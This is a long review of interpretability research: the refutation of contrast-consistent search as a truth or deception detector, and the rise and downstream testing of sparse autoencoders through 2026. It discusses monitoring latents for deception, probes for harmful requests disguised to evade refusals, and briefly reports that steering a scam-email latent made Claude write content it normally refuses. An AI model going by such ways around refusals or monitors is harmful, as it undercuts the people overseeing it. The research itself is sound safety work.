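The slope of this curve is 10p − 4, so its lowest point is at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2. Trained CCS probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions. They often classified "Yes" and "No" as both true or both false, and reached the right answer only because they tended to give the correct one a higher probability. Such outputs are hard to regard as a model's degrees of belief.

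Burns replied in the first comment under the post, agreeing with most of it, including the need to compare against random probes. But Burns pointed out that an improvement in accuracy from 75% to 95% removes four fifths of the errors. Burns also doubted that 20 orthogonal probes meant 20 different truth-like features, since the probes might all sort the statements in the same way. An example from later in the comments shows how this could happen. Put every true statement at (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1, …, −1), with 20 coordinates. The coordinate directions are orthogonal, but each one alone separates true from false, so they all classify every statement the same way. Roger had therefore shown that the direction CCS finds is not unique, but not that CCS would pick something other than truth.

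In May 2023 Emmons used the third row of the table to argue that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of the method's performance and that the new loss adds little. This reinterpretation needed no new experiment because the figures were already in the original paper.

There is a reason why the two methods agree. Let X and Y be the values of φ̃(x⁺) and φ̃(x⁻) along some direction. Normalization makes both average zero, so the variance of their difference is

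Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E is the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when the values are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. For a pair with values 2 and −2, the sum is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, and for 2 and 2 it is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use this identity to explain why CCS favours whatever varies most between the two halves of a pair. It also means that Farquhar and colleagues went too far when they wrote that principal component analysis ignores the consistency structure entirely.

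According to Farquhar and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann found in July 2023 that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth, and argued that consistency alone cannot guarantee that a probe has found truth.

### The proof of December 2023

Farquhar and colleagues turned that argument into a theorem. Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, and define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. Substituting these into the loss gives:

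- Consistency: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Confidence: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0.
- Final answer: ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h.

The loss is a sum of squares and can't go below zero, so this probe is optimal, and its answers are h. For example, h could be 1 if the question begins with "Is" and 0 otherwise.

| Question | Right answer | h | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
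|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is grass green? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are penguins fish? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets half the answers wrong and has a perfect score.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any chosen set of questions, replacing both probabilities with 1 minus themselves changes the probe's answers to those questions. In the cat example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum is still 0.1 away from 1, so the consistency loss stays at 0.01, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The original confidence loss would change, because it rewards values near 0 and ignores values near 1. Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason for this bias and proved the theorem for a corrected version that treats values near 0 and 1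 alike.

The theorems show that, as mathematical functions, some probes achieve a perfect loss without tracking truth. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the theorems don't show that a linear probe on real activations can express these functions, or that training would find them. But the theorems do mean that we can't infer from the loss alone that CCS finds truth. If it does, something about the model, the prompt or the training procedure must make truth the easiest feature to find, and only experiments can establish that.

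### Banana, shed and Alice

The experiments used three of the original datasets and three models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest. On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods fell to 50% accuracy on whether the review was favourable. Principal component analysis and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word instead. CCS's results depended on its random starting point, and a substantial number of its 50 runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still worked well, so the information about the review was still present.

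This is puzzling at first, because both halves of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give them the same probability. Laurito and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose the activations have a direction with the value +1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. In a banana review, x⁺ has +1 and x⁻ has −1, and in a shed review the values are reversed. The two halves are always opposite, as the loss requires, and the average over all x⁺ is 0, so normalization does not remove the direction. A probe that uses this direction will classify every banana review as favourable.

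Real data is unlikely to end in "Banana", so the second experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Burns's objection to the orthogonal probes doesn't apply to this result, because Alice's opinion is wrong for about half of the reviews, so a classifier that predicts her opinion can't be equivalent to one that predicts sentiment. The result is weaker evidence that CCS detects a character's beliefs, because, as Farquhar and colleagues noted, the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt.

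The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions, which showed it clearly only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a third experiment, an anti-capitalist Alice refused to classify any text as being about a company, but gave no opinion on the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla followed Alice, but the other unsupervised methods mostly did not. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this result on three other models, but they did reproduce the distraction by an explicit opinion, usually in a milder form.

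Ordinary prompt wording, like the distractors, affected the results. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the methods were more accurate on Chinchilla when the prompt told the model to take each question literally and avoid myths. If the methods detected the model's knowledge, this instruction should make little difference.

The team had started out hopeful about CCS and had spent a long time trying to build a deception detector with it. After the experiments, five of the six authors polled themselves. They gave a probability above 95% that CCS would not directly help anyone carry out a strategy for aligning AI with human intentions, and 70% that the same was true of the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency.

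### Repairs

Laurito and colleagues tried to fix the normalization step. They averaged the two activations of each pair, which should cancel out whatever depends on truth, grouped the pairs by what remained, and normalized each group separately. Among the banana reviews, every x⁺ has the value +1 on the troublesome direction, so subtracting the group's average removes that value.

| Accuracy on Mistral-7B | CCS | CCS with cluster normalization | Supervised probe |
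|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion added | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Plain true-or-false questions | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| The same, with a careful "professor" | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The repair works against distractors that fall into clear groups. It doesn't address the gap between the last two rows, and Laurito and colleagues say it can't separate a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

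In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem examined what each half of the CCS loss contributes in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They used Llama-2-7b and five datasets on which CCS scores between 87% and 100%. With the confidence loss alone, accuracy was still between 81% and 100%. With the consistency loss alone, it fell to between 60% and 70%. The consistency loss, which expresses the logic of negation and was the method's main appeal, therefore achieved little without the confidence loss.

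Their explanation is that consistency is cheap. Along one direction a pair may have the values 5 and −5, and along another 0.01 and −0.01. Both pairs add up to zero, but the second does so only because hardly anything varies there. The confidence loss steers the probe away from such empty directions and towards those with the most variance, whether or not they have to do with truth. Schouten and Bloem would rather look for directions along which the sum of the two halves varies much less than the activations themselves. One version of this is the equation

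(CᵀC − XᵀX)n = λn

where the rows of C are the sums x⁺ + x⁻ and the rows of X are all the single activations, both after normalization. The direction n with the most negative λ is the one on which adding the halves cancels the most. The equation has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point. Where CCS was reliable, the new method matched its accuracy almost exactly.

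The other values of λ are perhaps more useful than the accuracy, because they show whether a dataset isolates a single feature. In COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, two directions stood out. The first responded to whether an answer described something bad or good, such as guests who "went hungry" or guests who "were gracious". The second picked the right answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs. Checking the values of λ can reveal the problem that Farquhar and colleagues identified, but doesn't solve it.

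### Replacing the method

Burns is among the authors of a more radical change. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, stopped reading activations. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that the model itself finds coherent. It scores a labelled dataset D by

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where P adds up the log probability that the model gives to each label after seeing all the others, I counts logical contradictions, and α sets their relative weight. The first term is the new one. Labels that merely obey negation are easy to find, but the model must also be able to predict each label from the rest, which favours labels that express one concept it already has.

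Fine-tuned on its own labels in this way, a Llama model judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% when fine-tuned on correct labels. On TruthfulQA, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. Wen and colleagues also report that the algorithm beat CCS by a large margin on three benchmarks. To show its limits, they invented a reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The algorithm did no better than guessing at this reader's preferences, because the model does not associate mentions of the sun with good poetry. The method therefore still finds what is prominent in the model, and succeeds when that is what the user wants.

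*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, February 2026) tested this weakness by comparing CCS, principal component analysis, a relative of Wen's algorithm that needs less compute, and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. When the prompt said that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost over ten percentage points. When the task was to judge whether political claims were factually correct, all methods except some ensembles of principal components gave answers that tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts.

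CCS unexpectedly did as well as usual or better when its training set contained only wrong solutions, but it did significantly worse when the set contained only correct ones. When the data mixed mathematics with political value judgements, every method was about as confident on the value judgements as on the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues point out that such failures would go unnoticed in practice. People want unsupervised methods for questions they cannot answer themselves, so they would have no labels to show that a probe had learned something else.

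### From the paper to its refutation

The method and the claim about truth's special structure appeared together, so the count starts in December 2022.

| Event | Date | Months after December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First published doubt, by Huben | December 2022 | 0 |
| First test with new data, by Roger | March 2023 | 3 |
| Reinterpretation of the original figures, by Emmons | May 2023 | 5 |
| Tests by Levinstein and Herrmann | July 2023 | 7 |
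| Formal refutation, by Farquhar and colleagues | December 2023 | 12 |
| Criticism accepted in a paper co-authored by Burns | June 2025 | 30 |

The last row comes closest to a concession. In a passage on earlier work, Wen and colleagues cite Farquhar and colleagues for the point that CCS often cannot find knowledge, because many other prominent features satisfy the same logical conditions. Burns is one of the paper's 15 authors, so the passage may not reflect a personal change of mind. The three-month lag is the best documented, but the revision was narrower than the one that took twelve months. Roger's data showed that the probe was neither unique nor well calibrated, but did not settle whether it tracked truth.

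## Sparse autoencoders: what was claimed in 2023 and 2024

Contrast-consistent search looked for a single direction in a model's activations that stands for truth. A sparse autoencoder looks for thousands or millions of directions at once, and researchers then work out what each one stands for. Between September 2023 and June 2024, they took the method from small research models to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. The main claims were that people can make sense of many of these directions and, more ambitiously, that the directions are the units in which the model computes.

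### Superposition

Many neurons, the obvious units to study, respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is a proposed explanation, which Elhage and others at Anthropic developed in 2022. It says that a network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. Two numbers have room for only two perpendicular directions, but a network can fit in a third if it tolerates some overlap:

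d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

A feature's strength is estimated as the dot product of the activation and the feature's direction, with negative values set to zero. If only the third feature is present, with strength 2, the activation is (−1.2, −1.6) and the three readings are 0, 0 and 2, which is correct. If the first and third features are both present with strength 1, the activation is (0.4, −0.8) and the readings are 0.4, 0 and 0.4 instead of 1, 0 and 1. So the scheme works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Most features of text are sparse. For example, hardly any sentence mentions a given bridge. Real models also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leave room for many almost perpendicular directions and so reduce these errors.

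### From activations to latents and back

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its encoder turns an activation x into a list of latents f, usually many more than x has numbers. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from the latents:

f = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. In the standard version, training minimises

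L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty on the total size of the latents, and λ sets its weight. The directions have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the latents small and the directions long.

Take the activation (−1.2, −1.6) again, with λ = 0.1 and the constants at zero.

| Directions in use | Latents | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
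|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) and (0, −1) | 1.2 and 1.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | 1.95 | 0.0025 | 0.195 | 0.1975 |

The penalty favours the direction that the network used over two directions that rebuild the activation equally well. The last row shows a side effect called shrinkage: the loss is lowest when the latent's value is slightly below the feature's true strength. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues corrected this by computing separately which latents are active and how strong they are. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest latents.

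The loss takes no account of meaning, or of what the model does with the activation afterwards. Both have to be checked separately.

### Latents that people can describe

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (September 2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used an automated score to measure how interpretable their latents were. GPT-4 read text fragments that strongly activated a latent and described what they had in common. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other fragments, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On average, the latents scored higher than single dimensions of the model's activations, random directions and two older ways of decomposing data.

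"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" reported latents that were highly interpretable only relative to those found by other methods. The first five latents in one layer had interpretability scores of 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The advantage over other methods shrank in later layers and was small in the last one.

In October, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. One of the researchers then rated a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active.

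The best-known example is from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published in May 2024. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. When they fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Another latent responded to bugs in code. Raising it made Claude produce a false error message for correct code, and pushing it far below zero made Claude predict the output that a buggy program would have given without the bug.

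These experiments show that changing a latent changes behaviour in the way its description suggests, which is stronger evidence than association alone. Templeton and colleagues chose such examples because they were easy to interpret, but they also compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents again scored higher on average. The modest claim was therefore well supported by mid-2024.

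### Whether the latents are the model's own units

Most of these papers use "features" both for the latents and for whatever the model really represents. This makes it easy to slide from the modest claim that the latents are a useful description of the model to the ambitious claim that they are what it really represents. In announcing *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic promised "better units of analysis than individual neurons", which fits either claim. In the paper itself, Bricken and colleagues took "an agnostic position" on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

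"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) reported some evidence that its latents reflect how the model works. It compared latents from two models trained from different random starting points. The median correlation between a latent and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But both models had learned from the same text, so the matches might reflect the text rather than how the models work.

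To address this, they borrowed an idea from the randomization tests for saliency maps. They shuffled the trained model's weights and fitted an autoencoder to the shuffled model's activations. Many of the latents responded to a single token, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest. They concluded that training gives activations a richer structure than the text alone would. The method therefore had a null model from the start, though they judged the result by inspection and invited readers to look for themselves.

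The evidence against a fixed set of units came from the same papers. As a dictionary grows, its latents split. One latent for San Francisco in Templeton's smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues suspected that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarise, but they allowed that asking for the "correct number of features" might not be meaningful. Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty and found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy. They took the lack of a kink in the curve as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct.

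### What the latents were supposed to be good for

The work was motivated mostly by safety. If researchers could list every feature of a model, they might be able to guarantee that it would not deceive anyone. Cunningham and colleagues called this an "ambitious dream" and hoped that their method was a step towards it. More modestly, researchers might be able to detect deception by monitoring a latent for it, or turn off a bad behaviour by adjusting the corresponding latent.

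Templeton and colleagues found latents related to deception, flattery, bias and biological weapons. When they increased the activation of a latent for scam emails, Claude wrote a scam email that it normally refused to write. They warned against reading much into the existence of such latents, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. Their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. They estimated that their list of features was probably orders of magnitude short of complete, and that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take more computation than training the model had. This incompleteness is a serious obstacle to using latents to guarantee how a model will behave, but less of an obstacle to using a single reliable latent as a warning sign.

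For a few concepts, the researchers compared the autoencoder's latents with directions found by a method that needs less compute: taking the activations for one or a few examples of the concept and subtracting those for counterexamples. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer the model as intended. This favoured the autoencoder, but a direction built from so few examples is a weak baseline. The researchers wrote that "it remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice."

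### Keeping score without ground truth

Researchers had no list of a real model's features to check a dictionary against, so they judged progress by proxy metrics. Templeton and colleagues wanted interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour, and wrote that the training loss was "only a proxy for what we actually care about".

Sparsity is usually reported as L0, the average number of latents active at once. Reconstruction can be measured directly, as the error in x̂, or by its effect on the model. For the latter, researchers replace the activations with the reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts text:

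loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activations, and L_zero is its loss when those activations are set to zero. Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and advised taking the figure with "a significant grain of salt".

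Gao and colleagues showed that the percentage of loss recovered can be misleading. Their largest autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. The percentage is high because the baseline sets a whole layer's activations to zero, which harms predictions so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

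Sparsity and reconstruction can also both improve without any gain in understanding. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an unlimited dictionary could give every activation its own latent, which would allow perfect reconstruction with one active latent at a time but reveal nothing about structure. In practice, Templeton and colleagues tried a different sparsity penalty that improved their proxy metrics but made the latents harder to interpret. The design by Rajamanoharan and colleagues needed only half as many active latents for comparable reconstruction, but in a blinded study, raters scored its latents just 0.13 points higher on a scale from 0 to 2, with a confidence interval reaching down to zero.

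Automated interpretability scores come closer to the aim, but they can be high for descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores highly because it covers every case in which the unit is active, even though it also covers many others. Google DeepMind's interpretability team considered such scores useful but wrote that they should be "used with caution".

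None of these metrics measures whether a dictionary is useful for any task. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that there was no consensus on how to assess usefulness, and used human ratings of interpretability as a plausible substitute.

### The investment by mid-2024

The laboratories scaled up sparse autoencoders anyway. Anthropic's team had made scaling a major priority, and its largest dictionary grew from 131,072 latents to about 34 million in under eight months. Roughly 65% of these were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. OpenAI's team trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens and reduced the share of dead latents to 7%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models one of its two main goals.

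Outside critics could test sparse autoencoders without training their own, because much of this work was public. Gao and colleagues released their code and a full set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open suite for its Gemma 2 models. The suite includes dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents across the layers of the two-billion-parameter model.

### Absorption and the first comparisons with classifiers

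The first detailed criticism, *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, September 2024), used Gemma Scope to test latents on a question with a known answer, which letter a word starts with. One latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and did well as a classifier, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on the word "short".

The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the property "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the property "is the word 'short'" has the direction (0, 1). The activation for "sun" is then (1, 0), and the activation for "short", which has both properties, is (1, 1).

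| Directions of the two latents | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | Penalty on "short" (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-latent (1, 0), short-latent (0, 1) | S-latent at 1 | Both at 1 | 0.20 |
| S-latent (1, 0), short-latent (0.71, 0.71) | S-latent at 1 | Short-latent at 1.41 | 0.14 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly, apart from rounding, but the second is sparser because its short-latent has absorbed the first-letter information. The encoder computes the S-latent as max(0, x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". Anyone who looks at the words that activate the S-latent will see only words that start with S and will not notice that "short" is missing.

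Chanin and colleagues confirmed that this happens in the real model. Switching off the latent for "short" sharply reduced the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the part of the latent's direction that represents S. In a simulation with four known features, an autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. The team found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it.

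They also compared the best latent for each letter with an ordinary linear probe, and no autoencoder in the suite matched the probe. The probe was trained on labelled examples and the autoencoders were not, but its success shows that the activations contained the information. Gao and colleagues had run a comparison more favourable to autoencoders in June. On 61 classification tasks, the best latent beat the best single number in the raw activations, which is a much weaker baseline than a probe that combines all those numbers.

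Absorption narrows the modest claim, because a description may fit every text that activates a latent without letting us predict when the latent will be active. For an alarm meant to catch deception, the missed cases are the ones that matter. The founding papers already had examples of such gaps. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that responded only to apostrophes, but not to all of them. The Arabic latent missed a common prefix that activated a different latent, which Bricken and colleagues interpreted as several latents together covering Arabic script. Chanin and colleagues showed that the training objective can produce gaps.

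In 2024 Farrell and others also tried using latents to make a language model unlearn particular knowledge. Success at this task can be measured without judging whether the latents are interpretable. Most tests of this kind came in 2025.

Feature absorption was reported 12 months after the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, 11 months after the one by Bricken and colleagues, and four months after the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The starting date for the method is slightly uncertain, because Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had already posted an interim report on it. Cunningham and colleagues date that report to 2023, but *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) dates it to 2022.

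## Sparse autoencoders tested on downstream tasks, 2025 and 2026

By mid-2024, researchers had made three claims about sparse autoencoders: people can describe many of the latents, the latents are the units in which the model computes, and the latents are useful for tasks such as detecting deception. Few researchers had tested the third claim. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) listed three positive results, each a detailed study of a single example, and two negative ones. Chaudhary and Geiger had found that latents were worse than ordinary neurons at separating geographic facts. Farrell and others had found that adjusting latents was less effective than simpler methods at making a model unlearn bioweapons knowledge.

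Between January and March 2025, three groups ran broader comparisons. In all three, simpler methods did better.

### Steering and detection with 500 concepts

In January, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared latents with about ten other methods at detecting a concept in a text and at steering a model to work the concept into its answers. It used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each already had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

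For detection, a language model wrote both texts containing each concept and harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense. For steering, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while the researchers added a latent's direction to its activations. A second language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

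| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

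Difference in means is the average activation over 72 texts with the concept minus the average over 72 texts without it. Latents had outperformed Templeton and colleagues' weaker version of this baseline, but the advantage disappeared once the baseline used more examples.

The last two rows of the table separate the quality of the latents from the quality of their descriptions. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to pick the best latent for each concept, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So a suitable latent usually existed, but selecting by description picked a different one. This is evidence against the claim that people can describe latents reliably, at least when a language model writes the descriptions. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that these descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss more abstract concepts. But the detection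 task was also fairly easy, since just counting words scored 0.914. Choosing better latents for detection did not improve steering, where prompting still scored more than five times as high.

In May 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that latents do steer well if researchers select the right ones, and proposed an "output score" to help find them. Jørgensen and Hansen built on this idea a year later in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They matched latents with the tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches that passed their other filters. On several forums, steering with these latents came close to the LoRA score from AxBench but stayed below prompting. Leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the gain seems to have come from matching latents with labelled text.

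Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal. The LoRA score covers all of AxBench's concepts, while the new scores cover only tags for which a well-matched latent was found. The study shows that some latents steer well, but users may still not find a latent for the concept they want. Jørgensen and Hansen also describe steering with latents as a controlled form of damage to the model, and think it is more useful for confirming what a latent means than for running a product.

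### Classifiers under difficult conditions

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which latents should help. With plenty of clean data, an ordinary probe can find whatever information the activations contain, and an autoencoder can only lose some of it. But a probe trained on few or mislabelled examples may learn accidental patterns in the data, and using a short list of meaningful latents might protect against that.

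"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" tested probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each task, a probe was trained on the 16 or 128 sparse autoencoder latents whose average values differed most between the two classes in Gemma 2 9B. These probes were compared with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

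They then imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and only then scores it on test data. They tested whether adding latents to the practitioner's options raises that final score. This design avoids trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test score, which would make the method look better than it is. Validation scores are misleading when data is mislabelled or shifted, so in those cases they compared a single latent-based probe directly with logistic regression.

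| Condition | What varied | Effect of using latents |
|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | Nothing (up to 1,024 examples) | Slight loss; chosen for 14 of 113 tasks |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half the labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with changes such as another language or altered names | Often worse than logistic regression |

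One weakness of the design is that every task used layer 20, where the baselines had done best. If another layer represents a concept more cleanly, using layer 20 would put latents at a greater disadvantage than a dense probe, because the probe can combine many weak signals.

Kantamneni and colleagues had posted more encouraging results a few months earlier, but stronger baselines reversed them. At first they read the sparse autoencoder latents only at the last token of each text, and the latents beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Reading the latents across the whole text raised that share to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the comparison included an ordinary probe that could also combine information across tokens. Latents had also seemed good at exposing faulty datasets. In a collection of sentences labelled for grammar, one latent picked out ungrammatical sentences that had been marked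 as correct. The researchers found the same errors when they examined ordinary probes more carefully, though the latents had made the errors easier to see.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, reported the test closest to a real safety task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for harmful help, including requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. They tested the probes on 3,850 examples from other datasets, including kinds of disguise absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked dangerous. They expected probes that used latents to do better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn irrelevant details of the training data.

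Contrary to expectation, dense linear probes, which use the whole activation, generalised better than probes on sparse autoencoder latents. The dense probes were nearly perfect even on the new kinds of request. A probe on a single latent could not fit its training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but was distinctly worse on the new kinds of request.

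The team suspected that the gap arose because the autoencoders had been trained on too little conversation, but fine-tuning them on chat data closed only about half of it. The team also trained dense probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. These did worse on the new requests than dense probes trained on the original activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information, and restricting a probe to a few latents cannot be the only cause of the gap.

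Latents did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training examples differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the comparison, which probably helped the dense probes too. They note that this put the autoencoders at a slight disadvantage, though they think they could have found the problem without the autoencoders.

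The result is strong evidence about how useful sparse autoencoders are, but much weaker evidence about whether their latents are the model's own units. Gemma may have no single unit for harmful intent. If so, a perfect dictionary would list many smaller concepts, and a dense probe would do better by adding them up. Smith and colleagues allow for this explanation, but say it would still mean that autoencoders are unsuited to this task.

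The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being. They said their own probing results alone would not have justified this, but similar results from other groups had contributed. They were most worried by how few tasks anyone had found where latents beat a good baseline. They guessed the field had invested too much in the method.

They still saw some use for autoencoders, expected to keep using them for debugging, and said they might return to the research if somebody made progress on the main flaws. They encouraged others to study those flaws instead of trying to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. Six of the eight authors published Gemma Scope 2, a successor to their open suite, later in 2025.

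### Descriptions of latents from random networks

Other studies from early 2025 tested whether latents reflect anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the logic of the 2018 randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights.

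A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked words in a text activate the latent. In the larger models, descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as those from trained networks. A control that gave every word a new random representation each time it occurred scored close to chance, so the test can detect the absence of structure. In smaller models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones, as Bricken and colleagues had seen in a one-layer model in 2023.

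Language itself may explain the result. Each word is rare, and a random network may still represent different words differently. An autoencoder can then learn a latent for "Tuesday", and "responds to the word Tuesday" will describe it accurately even though the network has learned nothing about days of the week.

Heap and colleagues found support for this by using entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to four different words has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models.

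The claim that people can describe latents still holds, but a high description score is no longer good evidence that the latents are units of learned computation. The paper's own claim also became narrower. Its first title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the later one criticises only the metrics.

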